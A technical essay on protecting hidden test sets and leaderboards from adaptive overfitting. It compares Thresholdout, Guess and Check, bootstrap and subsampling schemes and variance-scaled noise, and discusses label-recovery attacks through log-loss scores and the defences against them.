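*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) used the sparse vector technique for a broader purpose two years before the Shaky Ladder. Its method, Thresholdout, returns an estimate for every submission, but uses the test set only when an estimate from the training data would be misleading.

### Thresholdout

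The organiser has a training set, a hidden test set, a threshold, a noise level and a budget, and draws random noise for the threshold. For each submission, the organiser does the following.

1. Compute the model's accuracy on the training set and on the test set.
2. Add the threshold noise and a fresh draw of noise to the threshold.
3. If the two accuracies differ by less than this noisy threshold, report the training accuracy.
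4. Otherwise, report the test-set accuracy plus fresh noise, draw a new threshold noise and reduce the budget by one.

With a threshold of 4 points, a model that scores 71% on the training set and 70% on the test set would normally get its training score of 71% back. A model that scores 90% on the training set and 72% on the test set would get roughly 72%. The organiser stops answering when the budget reaches zero.

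Dwork and colleagues tested the method on a common way of building a classifier. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random yes/no label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and a magnitude of at least 1/√n in each, then combined the k variables with the largest training correlations by an equal vote. With ordinary reuse of the test set, the classifier with k = 500 scored over 63% on both sets, averaged over 100 runs.

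Simple arithmetic reproduces this figure. About one variable in 20, or roughly 500 in total, passes both filters by chance. Their test-set correlations average about 0.015, or 1.5 standard deviations. Summed over 500 variables, these correlations put the average vote 0.34 standard deviations on the correct side of zero, which gives an accuracy of 63%.

Dwork and colleagues then repeated the analysis through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04 and Gaussian noise of 0.01, and the overfitting to the test set essentially disappeared. Training and test correlations rarely differ by as much as 0.04 in this setting, so for almost every variable the analyst got back a number they already had from the training data. The resulting classifier overfits the training set, where it should score about 70%, and the large gap makes Thresholdout return the test score with noise added. When the gap is below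 the threshold, a reported accuracy can be off by up to 4 points. In a second experiment, 20 variables carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

The theorem behind Thresholdout allows the number of submissions to grow exponentially with n, as long as the number that overfit the training data stays below about n². Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, summarises this by saying that the number of uses grows roughly with the square of the test-set size. But the constants are large. For 1,000 submissions, an error of 10 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1.7 million test examples for each unit of budget, whereas fresh data for all 1,000 submissions would take only 530,000. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used less noise.

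Thresholdout needs a training accuracy to compare with the test accuracy, but a leaderboard organiser who receives only answer files has none. Dwork and colleagues point out that any other estimate can take its place, so participants could send their own estimate with each file. But if the threshold is 4 points, a participant could claim 3 points too much and often have the claim confirmed. An attacker could also learn from the comparison by claiming 54% for a random file, because the outcome would then depend on whether the file scored above or below one half. About half of these submissions would use up budget, so the budget limits the attack, but it would also run out for everyone else. Hardt recommends the Ladder over Thresholdout for leaderboards because the Ladder is more accurate there.

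### Guess and Check

Rogers and colleagues built on Thresholdout with a method that attaches a margin of error to every answer. The organiser splits the data into a guess set and a check set. Any method, including the Gaussian mechanism or Thresholdout, can use the guess set to propose an estimate and a margin, such as 71% plus or minus 10 points. The organiser then computes the accuracy on the check set, which has its own margin. If the guess is close enough to the check-set accuracy for the proposed margin to be safe, the organiser releases the guess. Otherwise the organiser releases the check-set accuracy, rounded coarsely enough to limit what it reveals.

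The check adds no noise. The proof that it is valid counts possible histories, as the proof for the Ladder does. A successful check reveals only that the guess was good, so the number of histories grows slowly until a guess fails.

Each failed guess widens the check's own margin. With a check set of 5,000 examples, a proposed margin of 10 points and 95% confidence overall, Hoeffding's inequality gives the check a margin of 2.2 points for the first submission. By the thousandth submission, this margin is 4.3 points if every guess has passed, 5.4 points after one failure and about 7.7 points after four. Once it reaches 10 points, the organiser has to propose wider margins or stop.

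Rogers and colleagues compared the mechanisms on up to 40,000 queries, averaging 20 runs and tuning each mechanism to this sequence of queries. They counted how many queries each mechanism answered before any error exceeded 0.1. With more than 5,000 examples, Thresholdout answered all 40,000 within that error. The Gaussian mechanism did not, even on the largest dataset they tried.

This does not show that Thresholdout is better against a determined attacker. Most of the queries were random and independent of earlier answers, and the adaptive ones came only at perfect squares, about one query in 200. For the independent queries, an ordinary average over the training data is already accurate, and Thresholdout returns it without noise. The Gaussian mechanism adds noise to all 40,000 answers, and its error is the largest error among them. The test is closer to a leaderboard where most participants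 pay little attention to earlier scores than to one under constant attack.

Guess and Check proved much tighter margins than the worst-case theory. With Gaussian guesses, it certified roughly 100 times as many queries as the best bound for the Gaussian mechanism alone, and with about 2,000 examples or more it beat simple methods such as using fresh data for each query. With Thresholdout guesses and at least 8,000 examples, it certified close to 100 times more again. Lowering the allowed failure probability from 5% to 0.5% made almost no difference to Guess and Check, but sharply worsened the bound for the Gaussian mechanism.

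In another run, on 30,000 examples, the margin started at 6 points and widened by a factor of 1.4 after each failure, up to a limit of 17. Only four guesses in 40,000 failed, and the stated margin was almost always within a factor of two of the actual error. An organiser could therefore publish a realistic margin that grows only when participants overfit.

### Resampling the test set

Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, added randomness to the Ladder. They work on biomedical prediction contests, where a leaderboard may be based on a few dozen patients. They used the version of the Ladder that requires a paired test to show an improvement, and let the organiser choose the test's significance level.

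Their attack uses the position of the last jump in the displayed score. An attacker with 1,000 candidate variables submits 1,000 models, each using one variable. The variable behind the last jump must predict the leaderboard answers well, so the attacker keeps it. The attacker then submits 999 models that combine it with each remaining variable, and repeats the process. In a simulation with no real signal, ten rounds cut the displayed mean squared error from about 1, the error of always predicting the average, to about 0.4. On new data the error should have stayed near 1.

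The leaderboard in this simulation had only about 40 examples, and ten rounds take almost 10,000 submissions. No guarantee for the Ladder covers this case, since even n^(−1/3) is 0.29 for n = 40. The attack is still a warning that a record reveals which submission set it, even when the organiser reports nothing else. A stricter significance level reduced the overfitting but did not remove it.

Their remedy, LadderBoot, changes the displayed score. The organiser draws n examples from the test set at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, and computes the score on this sample. The organiser does this b times and displays the average. When a submission fails to improve on the best score, the organiser draws new samples for the old best model, so the displayed score changes slightly every time and real improvements are harder to spot.

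The score on one resampled set varies around the test-set score with almost exactly the same standard deviation as the sampling error. Averaging b of these scores divides that standard deviation by √b, so the noise multiple is c = 1/√b, which is 0.32 for b = 10, 0.1 for b = 100 and 0.03 for b = 1,000. Against the majority attack, even c = 0.32 would cancel only about 9% of the attacker's submissions.

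In the simulations, too, only the smallest b helped much. The last jump remained visible with 100 or 1,000 resamples but was hard to locate with ten. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also used brain-scan data from 628 people, with the outcomes shuffled to remove any signal. LadderBoot overfitted less than the Ladder at all nine combinations of significance level and b, but it still overfitted when there were many resamples and the significance level was lenient.

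LadderBoot has no proven limit on its error. Blum and Hardt's theorem covers scores between 0 and 1, but squared errors have no upper limit. The theorem also does not cover the display of resampled scores. Chaibub Neto and colleagues therefore suggest that organisers simulate attacks on their own data before a contest to estimate a safe number of submissions, though they acknowledge that this gives only a rough guide.

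Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose rejecting identical or closely correlated submissions to stop attackers from averaging out the noise. But the organiser redraws the noise for the best model whenever a submission fails to improve on it, so an attacker could still submit a series of different bad models and average the displayed scores. The organiser could prevent this by leaving the displayed score unchanged until the next improvement, but the display would then show exactly when each improvement occurred.

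### Scoring on random subsets

Even b = 1 gives a noise multiple of only 1, so an organiser who wants more noise can draw fewer than n examples. Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, proved that subsampling protects against adaptive submissions without any added noise.

For each submission, the organiser draws m test examples at random with replacement and reports the share the model gets right. The draw must be new for every submission, and participants must not learn which examples it contained. A fixed public subset like Kaggle's does not protect against overfitting in this way.

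Scoring on m examples drawn from n gives a noise multiple of c = √(n/m) for a model near 50%, so using a ninth of the test set corresponds to c = 3. With the earlier rule c ≈ 0.8·k^(1/4), the subset should have about 1.6n/√k examples. Blanc's analysis also leads to a size of order n/√k. The table below compares these subset sizes with splitting the test set into separate pieces, for 10,000 test examples. The noise column gives the standard deviation in percentage points.

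| Submissions (k) | Random subset | Noise from the subset | Separate piece for each submission | Sampling error on the piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,571 | 1.3 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 497 | 2.2 | 10 | 15.8 |
| 10,000 | 157 | 4.0 | 1 | 50.0 |

The organiser can also score each submission on a random subset of the test examples. The subsets overlap, so a submission can still overfit, but the scores are far more precise than if each submission had its own separate piece of the test set. Blanc showed that the number of examples needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions, as it does with Gaussian noise.

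Differential privacy does not give this result. Suppose a file gets exactly one example right, and the organiser scores it on one random example. The score is 1 with probability 1/n. If someone swaps out the example the file gets right, a score of 1 becomes impossible. Differential privacy has to allow for this worst case, so its guarantee covers only about n single-example scores. Blanc instead averages over which examples might be missing. The one that matters is rarely among them, so the guarantee covers about n².

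The proof shows that the scores reveal at most 4 nats of information for every n examples drawn, which is at most 199 nats in the row for 1,000 submissions. By the bound of Rogers and colleagues, the typical inflation of a later submission is then at most about 10 points. For Gaussian noise of the same size, their analysis gives about 7 points. Both figures hold even if participants adapt every submission. The difference may come from the proofs rather than the methods, because the majority attack gains almost the same under both methods.

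Random subsets do have some practical advantages. The organiser runs each model on only part of the test set, which saves money when the model is expensive to run. The noise is also smaller for accurate models. With 497 examples, its standard deviation is 2.2 points for a model with 50% accuracy and 1.3 points for one with 90%. Organisers can also stop drawing examples early when a score is clearly far from the value they want to check.

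The smaller noise for accurate models also helps attackers who start with a good model. Suppose an attacker knows the answers to 80% of the questions and guesses the rest by coin flip. Scoring on a random ninth of the test set then divides the effective number of submissions by only about 17, compared with 46 for Gaussian noise at c = 3, because a submission with 90% accuracy gets less noise. Using a smaller subset or adding Gaussian noise would give better protection against this attack.

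### What each method needs in advance

The right amount of plain Gaussian noise grows with k^(1/4), where k is the number of submissions, so choosing it requires an estimate of k. The alternatives replace or supplement this estimate with other information.

| Method | What the organiser must fix in advance | Also needed for each submission |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Noise level, based on expected k | Nothing |
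| Thresholdout | Threshold, noise level and budget for disagreements | Training accuracy or another estimate |
| Guess and Check | Split of the data and failure probability | A guess and a margin of error |
| Bootstrap Ladder | Significance level, b and a submission limit | Nothing |
| Random subsets | Subset size, based on expected k | Nothing |

Thresholdout is the least sensitive to the number of submissions, k, because its theorem depends only on the logarithm of k, but the organiser must guess how many submissions will overfit. Guess and Check needs neither number. Its margins widen as guesses fail, so a bad forecast makes the scores less precise but doesn't make the stated margins wrong. Random subsets need the same forecast as Gaussian noise, but the limit on information depends only on the total number of examples drawn, so an organiser who sees more submissions than expected can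 use smaller subsets from then on.

The number of rounds of adaptation also matters. In *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*, an analysis that made 400 queries at once and then one query based on the answers had the lowest error when each round used separate data. When each of 400 queries depended on the earlier ones, Gaussian noise lowered the error. The majority attack, like the first analysis, has only two rounds.

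For a benchmark that receives only answer files, scoring on random subsets is the closest substitute for Gaussian noise. Thresholdout and Guess and Check suit organisers who control the whole process, such as a company testing its own models, because such organisers have the training or validation scores and no reason to misreport them.

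## What the noise costs honest participants

Gaussian noise makes every reported score less precise, including the scores of participants who never try to fit the test set. An honest model's reported score has a standard deviation of √(1 + c²)/(2√n), the same as an exact score on n/(1 + c²) examples. The loss of precision is equivalent to discarding half of the examples at c = 1, four fifths at c = 2 and nine tenths at c = 3. With c = 3, scores on 10,000 examples are as precise as exact scores on 1,000.

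The noise slows the attacker by the same factor, 1 + c². But the attacker can compensate with more random files, which take almost no effort to produce, while the organiser can recover the lost precision only by collecting more examples.

Honest participants lose less precision to noise when the test questions come in related groups, because their scores are already less precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gives a standard error of 0.44 points, but allowing for the grouping raises it to 1.34. Noise at c = 3 would have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is equivalent to discarding a little over half of the passages, compared with nine tenths of the questions if they were independent. The noise would still slow a majority attack tenfold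 on a yes/no test with such groups, because the attacker's random guesses are independent across questions.

### Two models in the wrong order

Most people read a leaderboard to compare models. Each reported score has its own noise, and the difference between two noise draws has a standard deviation √2 times that of one draw. If the test-set accuracies of two models differ by g, the noise reverses their order with probability

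Φ( −g·√(2n)/c ).

The table gives this probability for the added noise alone.

| Gap in test-set accuracy | n = 10,000, c = 1 | n = 10,000, c = 3 | n = 500, c = 1 | n = 500, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8% | 32% | 38% | 46% |
| 3 points | under 0.1% | 8% | 17% | 38% |
| 10 points | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 15% |

On 500 examples, noise at c = 3 has a standard deviation of 6.7 points. Ranking two models whose scores differ by 1 point is then almost a coin flip, and the noise reverses even a 10-point lead about one time in seven.

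Exact scores can also put models in the wrong order because of sampling error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) studied more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that, on many benchmarks, the difference between two models' scores has about the same standard error as one model's score. For two models near 50% whose true accuracies differ by 1 point, exact scores therefore give the wrong order about 2% of the time on 10,000 examples and 33% of the time on 500. Adding noise at c = 3 raises these figures to 32% and 46%. The noise causes nearly all of the errors on the larger test set, but the smaller one could hardly distinguish the models even without noise.

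Many language-model benchmarks are about as small as the second case. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) analysed the exact scores of 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. They resampled the tasks to see how much the ranking depended on the choice of tasks, and found a leading group of 13 systems that the benchmark could not separate. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Noise at c = 3 would be more than eight times that median gain, and the benchmark would need about 35,000 tasks to reduce the noise to 0.8 points.

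Noise also inflates the leader's score. The two systems tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified scored 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimate that luck in the choice of tasks accounts for 0.9 points of this. If the organiser added noise at c = 3 to the scores of 13 equally good systems, the luckiest would typically gain 11 points, so a system at 78% would lead the table with 89%. Noise could not protect SWE-bench Verified, because its task-level results are public, but it would inflate the leader's score just as much on a hidden benchmark of the same size. Two of the 14 benchmarks that Xu and colleagues examined have only 50 tasks, for which noise at c = 3 would be 21 points.

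### Models far from 50% accuracy

The noise multiple c is relative to the sampling error at 50% accuracy. This suits the plain majority attack, whose random files score near 50% on a yes/no test. Honest models are usually more accurate, so their sampling error is smaller. The table below gives figures for 10,000 examples and c = 3, in percentage points except for the last column.

| Model's accuracy | Sampling error | Added noise | Exact test set of equal precision |
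|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1,000 examples |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1.5 | 385 examples |
| 99% | 0.1 | 1.5 | 44 examples |

About a quarter of the scores reported for a model with 99% accuracy would be above 100%. That model makes half as many mistakes as one with 98% accuracy, but the noise would reverse their order 32% of the time.

### Models scored on the same examples

Paired tests, such as the one Blum and Hardt ran on the Kaggle photo contest, need exact results for each question. Miller shows how much precision they gain. If SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores and ρ is the correlation between the models' results, the standard error of the difference is

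√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ·SE_A·SE_B ).

For language models ρ is usually positive, so the last term reduces the error. If ρ were negative, pairing would make the comparison less precise, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out. For two models with equal standard errors and ρ = 0.5, the formula halves the variance compared with treating the scores as independent. Miller's worked example uses the same correlation but gives a reduction of only a third, which appears to be an arithmetic error. Wang's rule corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

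Adding noise to each score removes most of this advantage, because the two noise draws are independent and do not cancel. Under Wang's rule, a comparison of two noisy scores near 50% is only as precise as a paired comparison on n/(1 + 2c²) examples, or one nineteenth of the test set at c = 3. A developer testing a small change loses far more precision. If two versions of a model differ in correctness on 4% of 10,000 examples, the standard error of their difference is 0.2 points. Noise at c = 3 raises it to 2.1 points, which is what exact scores would give on about 88 examples.

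HumanEval has 164 programming problems. By Wang's figures, two models scoring near 50% on it must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the analyst treats their scores as independent, or by 8 points if the analyst pairs their results by problem. If the analyst also runs each model many times and averages its results on each problem, 2 to 4 points are enough. With noise at c = 3 on each published score, the difference would have to be at least 32 points, however often the developer ran the models before submitting.

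### Noise scaled to the variance

An organiser can reduce these costs by adding less noise to scores that vary less. Feldman and Steinke (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis*, analysed a simple way of doing so. For each submission, the organiser computes the test-set average μ and the variance s² of the per-example results, then reports

μ + ξ·√( max( s²/t, 1/T ) ),

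where ξ is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. They set t = n·√(2·ln(2k)/k) and T = n²/k. For k = 1,000 submissions on 10,000 examples, this gives noise of 1.4 points for a model at 50%, 0.9 points at 90% and 0.3 points at 99%.

The term 1/T sets a minimum noise level of 0.3 points in this example, which already applies to the model at 99%. Without this minimum, a participant with a fully correct file could confirm that immediately, because its results would all be the same and the noise would be zero.

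Feldman and Steinke proved that the error shrinks along with the noise. Let τ = √(√(2k·ln(2k))/n), and let sd be the true standard deviation of a submission's per-example results. If each answer's error is divided by the larger of τ·sd and τ², the largest of the k ratios is at most 4 on average. Ignoring logarithms, this is as accurate as scoring every submission on a fresh sample of n/√k examples. In the example above, the bound is 22 points for a model with 50% accuracy, 13 points at 90% and 5 points at 99%.

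The bound limits only an average. Feldman and Steinke replace the 4 with 40 to get a bound that holds with 90% probability, but the new bound guarantees nothing at 50% or 90% accuracy on 10,000 examples.

As with random subsets, differential privacy could not give this result, because it has to allow for the worst single example. Feldman and Steinke instead measure how much the output distribution changes when the organiser leaves out one example, averaged over all n examples. They show that this average limits the information in the scores.

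*Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median* (Feldman and Steinke, 2017) describes an earlier method that does give a guarantee with high probability. The method computes the score on many small groups of examples and releases a differentially private approximate median of the results. With groups of t examples, the error in the score of a classifier with a low error rate p is of order √(p/t), compared with √(1/t) for noise of a fixed size. The number of examples required still grows with √k, and the method is more complicated than adding noise.

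In 2023, Shenfeld and Ligett, in *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity*, proved a high-probability guarantee for plain Gaussian noise. Suppose each query has a range of at most Δ and a standard deviation of at most s. To keep all k answers within ε of the truth, the organiser needs a number of examples of order

max( Δ/ε, s²/ε² ) · √k,

apart from a logarithm. The standard analysis based on differential privacy has Δ²/ε² in place of the maximum. For accuracy scores and an error of 1 point, the first factor is 2,500 at 50% accuracy, 900 at 90% and 100 at 99%, while the older analysis gives 10,000 in every case.

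The organiser has to know a limit on s beforehand, although the limit can differ between submissions. Shenfeld and Ligett also found that too high a limit makes a submission's score noisier than necessary, while too low a limit makes it more precise but later scores less reliable. If the organiser accepts participants' own claims about their accuracy, a dishonest participant could therefore weaken the test set's protection. Feldman and Steinke's noise avoids this problem because the organiser measures the variance on the hidden examples.

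The explicit constants are still too large for most benchmarks. To estimate the accuracy of 1,000 submissions near 50% to within 10 points with 95% confidence, the formula in the 2021 version of *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity* requires about 3.6 million examples, nearly seven times as many as testing every submission on fresh data. The guarantee needs fewer examples than fresh data only above roughly 50,000 submissions. If the per-example scores of every submission have a standard deviation of at most 0.1, as at 99% accuracy, the number falls to about 120,000, but a margin of 10 points is of little use for such models.

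As with random subsets, adding less noise to accurate models' scores helps an attacker who already knows many of the answers. If the attacker knows 80% of them, scaling the noise to the variance cuts it by 40% and increases the attacker's gain by about 60%. The trade-off is still reasonable, because such an attacker has fewer answers left to gain. For this attacker, the calculation behind the k^(1/4) rule gives a best noise level 55% below the one for an attacker who guesses every answer.

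The same idea restores much of the benefit of paired comparisons. Feldman and Steinke mention the difference between two candidate models as a typical low-variance query. An organiser could report a submission's margin over the current leader as a single number with its own noise. If the two models differ in correctness on 4% of 10,000 examples, setting c = 3 relative to this smaller variance gives noise of 0.6 points, compared with 2.1 points for the difference between two noisy scores. The chance that the noise reverses a 1-point lead falls from 32% to 5%.

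### Fewer submissions instead of noise

An organiser can also slow the majority attack by accepting fewer submissions. On 10,000 examples, an attacker gains about 3.2 points from either 1,000 submissions with noise at c = 3 or 100 submissions with exact scores. Accepting a tenth as many submissions keeps every score exact, but honest participants can test only a tenth as many ideas on the leaderboard.

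Which of the two hurts a developer more depends on how different the ideas are. Suppose a developer can submit either 10 candidate models for exact scores or 100 for scores with noise at c = 3, and picks the one with the highest reported score. The table shows how many percentage points the chosen model's true accuracy is above the average candidate's. It assumes accuracies near 50%, Wang's rule for the sampling error and normally distributed true accuracies.

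| Standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracy | 10 exact, n = 10,000 | 100 noisy, n = 10,000 | 10 exact, n = 500 | 100 noisy, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 1 point | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 points | 4.6 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Noise is the better choice when the candidates differ a lot and the test set is large, because even a noisy score can identify a model that is several points ahead. When the remaining improvements are small, or the test set has only a few hundred examples, ten exact scores are more useful than 100 noisy ones. This comparison slightly favours noise, since it assumes that the developer can produce ten times as many models without extra resources. But a developer with 100 noisy submissions can also use some of them to rescore the best candidates, which a strict limit doesn't allow.

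Adding noise and limiting submissions are equivalent defences only against an attacker who guesses every answer. If the attacker varies the answers on only a fifth of the questions, the organiser would need to cut submissions 46-fold to match noise at c = 3.

A team can get around its submission limit by opening extra accounts, and ten accounts cancel out a tenfold cut in that limit. Checks for duplicate submissions may not catch this. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a paper about a Kaggle competition, describes a notebook that loads another participant's shared model adapter, adds a little Gaussian noise to all 12,010 of its weight tensors and repackages it as a new submission. The paper does not measure how the altered adapter scored, but the procedure could turn one strong entry into many that look independent.

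Extra accounts weaken noise as well, since they supply the submissions needed to overcome it. But at c = 3 an attacker still needs ten times as many accounts as under the same submission limit with exact scores. An organiser who combines noise with a submission limit can therefore keep both moderate. Halving the number of submissions and setting c = 2 slows the attack tenfold, as c = 3 does alone, but reduces the noise on 10,000 examples from 1.5 points to 1.0.

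### Exact scores for one final ranking

Noise protects the test set only while participants can still adjust their entries in response to the scores. A competition with a closing date can therefore show noisy scores while it runs and rank the final entries by exact scores. The final table then has the full precision of the test set, and the organiser can run paired tests on the leading entries.

If the organiser uses the same examples for the running leaderboard and the final ranking, overfitting can still inflate the exact scores. In the example with 1,000 submissions on 10,000 examples, the attacker's final file would have an exact score about 3.2 points too high. Ranking on a separate private set, as Kaggle does, removes this inflation but leaves fewer examples for the running leaderboard. Noise for a given c is larger on the smaller set, so participants get a more reliable final ranking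 but less reliable feedback during the competition.

Honest participants may also enter the wrong model, because teams that must choose their final entries usually rely on the public scores. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* describes a Kaggle competition in which choosing by public score would have meant discarding a model with a private score of 0.860 and keeping a weaker one, even without added noise. Noise makes such mistakes more frequent.

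The organiser can avoid these problems by giving every submission an exact private score after the deadline, but that favours teams that submit a lot. Among 1,000 equally good models near 50% accuracy, the luckiest would score a little over a percentage point above the average on 8,400 private examples, the number in the Kaggle photo contest.

If a benchmark has no closing date, the organiser can never safely publish exact scores on examples still in use. They can instead retire a batch of test examples, publish exact scores on it, and move the noisy leaderboard to new ones. This requires a steady supply of new examples, which the organiser could otherwise use to enlarge the test set.

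## Scores that reveal more than one accuracy figure

The noise levels in the earlier sections assume that replacing one test example changes the score by at most 1/n, which is true for accuracy. Log loss, a common score in competitions where participants submit probabilities, doesn't satisfy this assumption because one example can change it by much more. Benchmarks that publish a separate score for each task have a different problem, since every submission returns several numbers instead of one.

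### Why log loss needs more noise

If a submission gives probability pᵢ to the correct answer of question i, its log loss is

−(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ,

and lower is better. Giving the correct answer a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the sum, 0.5 adds 0.7 and 0.01 adds 4.6. The penalty has no upper limit as the probability approaches zero, so a single confident mistake can move the score by any amount.

Organisers usually replace very small probabilities with a floor, such as 10⁻¹⁵. One example can then add at most 34.5/n to the log loss, which is still 34.5 times as much as it can add to accuracy. A participant can exploit this by submitting only probabilities at the floor or next to 1. The log loss is then 34.5 times the error rate, so dividing the reported score by 34.5 gives the error rate, and therefore the accuracy, with 34.5 times less noise. On 10,000 yes/no questions, noise of 0.015 would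 mean c = 3 for accuracy scores. For this participant it means c below 0.1, and the majority attack works almost as well as with exact scores.

To restore the protection, the organiser has to scale the noise to the largest effect one example can have on the released scores. The table shows the noise equivalent to c = 3 on 10,000 yes/no questions.

| Score | Largest effect of one example | Noise needed |
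|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1/n | 0.015 |
| Log loss, floor 0.05 | 2.9/n | 0.04 |
| Log loss, floor 0.01 | 4.6/n | 0.07 |
| Log loss, floor 10⁻¹⁵ | 34.5/n | 0.52 |

A submission that predicts 50% for every question has a log loss of 0.69, so noise of 0.52 would make the leaderboard useless. A floor of 0.01 on predicted probabilities makes the noise tolerable, but a model that correctly predicts an answer with 99.9% probability then scores no better than one that gives it 99%.

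### Recovering labels from log loss

When the organiser adds no noise, an attack can do much more damage than a majority vote. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, showed this in a Kaggle competition on cervical cancer screening. Participants sorted 512 test images into three classes and could submit five times a day. Kaggle reported the log loss on all 512 images. After 98 rounds, Whitehill had recovered every label, reached a log loss of 0.00000 and ranked fourth of 848, without training a classifier.

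The method works because a participant can assign different probabilities to different questions. Two questions with three classes each have nine possible answer keys, and with suitable probabilities each key produces a different log loss, so one score identifies the key. Whitehill recovered up to six labels at a time this way, giving every class an equal probability on the questions not yet probed so that they added a known amount to the score.

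The competition's second stage used a larger test set, but for about two weeks its leaderboard still used only the same 512 images, and Whitehill kept the perfect score. Kaggle then ranked everyone on the full set to award the $100,000 prize. Whitehill, who had given every class equal probability for the other 75% of the images, fell to 225th.

The floor limits how many labels one score can reveal. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, the average loss on the questions under test can vary by at most 34.5, and the losses for all 3^m possible answer keys to m questions must fit within that range. Whitehill calculated that for ten questions, some keys must have losses within 0.0006 of each other. In practice, the attack worked for at most six questions. With six, the closest keys differed by only about 0.00002 in the published score, which averages over all 512 images, so very little noise would have stopped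 this version of the attack.

### What a single noisy score can reveal

A participant can make the differences larger by submitting more extreme probabilities. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) proves that a single log-loss score can reveal all the labels of a test set, for any number of classes, if nothing limits the precision of the numbers. The participant needs neither a model nor the test questions.

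On an ordinary computer, one exact score reliably revealed about ten yes/no labels. Aggarwal and colleagues recovered all 25,000 labels of a film review dataset with 5,000 submissions, and the calculations took 53 milliseconds.

They also proved that, for yes/no labels, one score is enough when the organiser adds an error of up to τ, however large τ is. The participant only has to choose probabilities for which the scores of any two answer keys differ by more than 2τ. This result depends on several conditions:

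- The participant knows the number of examples and an upper limit on the error.
- The organiser computes the score on all the examples.
- The organiser accepts probabilities as close to 0 or 1 as the participant likes and calculates with unlimited precision.

The last condition is the least realistic, because the necessary numbers grow doubly exponentially with the number of labels. Aggarwal and colleagues proved that no single-score attack can avoid this growth. In their simulations with ordinary precision, one score could reveal a complete answer key of 12 labels when the error was at most 0.01, 8 labels when it was at most 0.1, and 6 labels when it was at most 1.

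These simulations had no floor like Kaggle's. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, the scores of all possible keys fit into a range of 34.5, so one score could identify at most 10, 7 and 4 labels at the same three error levels. Larger test sets are safer. On 10,000 yes/no questions, changing one label moves the score by at most 0.0035, so a participant can't be certain of any label from a single score if the error can be 0.002 or more in either direction.

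Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the participant can never be certain of what they infer from a score. With both a floor and noise scaled to it, submitting unequal probabilities gives the participant no further advantage. If the participant knows nothing about the labels, a noisy log-loss score then carries no more information than a noisy accuracy score with the same c.

### Other loss functions

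*Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) extended the attack to many other scores, including multi-class log loss. Another example is the Itakura–Saito loss, whose penalty grows like 1/p as the probability p of the correct answer falls, much faster than log loss. On a dataset of 2,201 Titanic passengers, 220 scores were enough to recover every label when the error was at most 0.0001, and 1,100 when it was at most 1. The paper also showed that a participant can build the chosen predictions into the last layers of any neural network, so asking for models instead of answer files doesn't prevent the attack.

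Squared error is an exception. Aggarwal and colleagues showed only that, without noise, different answer keys can produce different squared errors. The squared error of a probability lies between 0 and 1, so one example moves the average over n examples by at most 1/n, as with accuracy. An organiser who wants to reward good probabilities can therefore use squared error with the same noise as for accuracy.

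### Defences against label recovery

Whitehill recommends ranking participants only on examples that never contributed to a reported score. The screening competition did not fully follow this rule, because its final test set still included the 512 images whose labels Whitehill had recovered. Holding back examples in this way protects only the final ranking, as with any private test set.

Keeping the scored examples secret does not protect the labels if the same examples are scored every time. Whitehill simulated a test set of 2,048 examples in which only a fixed, secret quarter counted towards the score. The recovered labels were 93.6% correct when the organiser rounded scores to five decimals, 59.4% at three decimals and 38.8% at one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Rounding helps here because the attack needs very precise scores. It would not help against a majority attack with extreme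 probabilities, because the log losses of random files on 512 three-class examples then have a standard deviation of about 0.7, seven times the coarsest rounding step.

Aggarwal and colleagues suggest scoring each submission on a random subset of unknown size, which prevents the participant from working out the maximum error. But random subsets protect log loss less well than accuracy. A participant can predict 50% for most yes/no questions, which adds the same loss whichever examples the organiser draws, so the draw creates no noise on those questions.

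Their other suggestion is randomised response, in which the organiser changes some labels at random before computing any scores. Participants who recover the labels then can't be sure that any particular label is genuine. This protects the privacy of people in a medical dataset, for example, but it doesn't protect the leaderboard, because a participant who submits the altered labels still gets a perfect score.

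The later paper recommends differential privacy with calibrated noise. No finite amount of noise is enough for log loss without a floor on the predicted probabilities, so the organiser has to set one first.

### A separate score for every task

Publishing a benchmark's score on each task helps an attacker, even though each score stays between 0 and 1. Suppose the benchmark has d tasks with n/d yes/no questions each. The score of a random file varies √d times as much on one task as on the whole benchmark. An attacker who runs the majority attack on each task separately therefore gets √d times the usual advantage from every vote, which is equivalent to making d times as many submissions.

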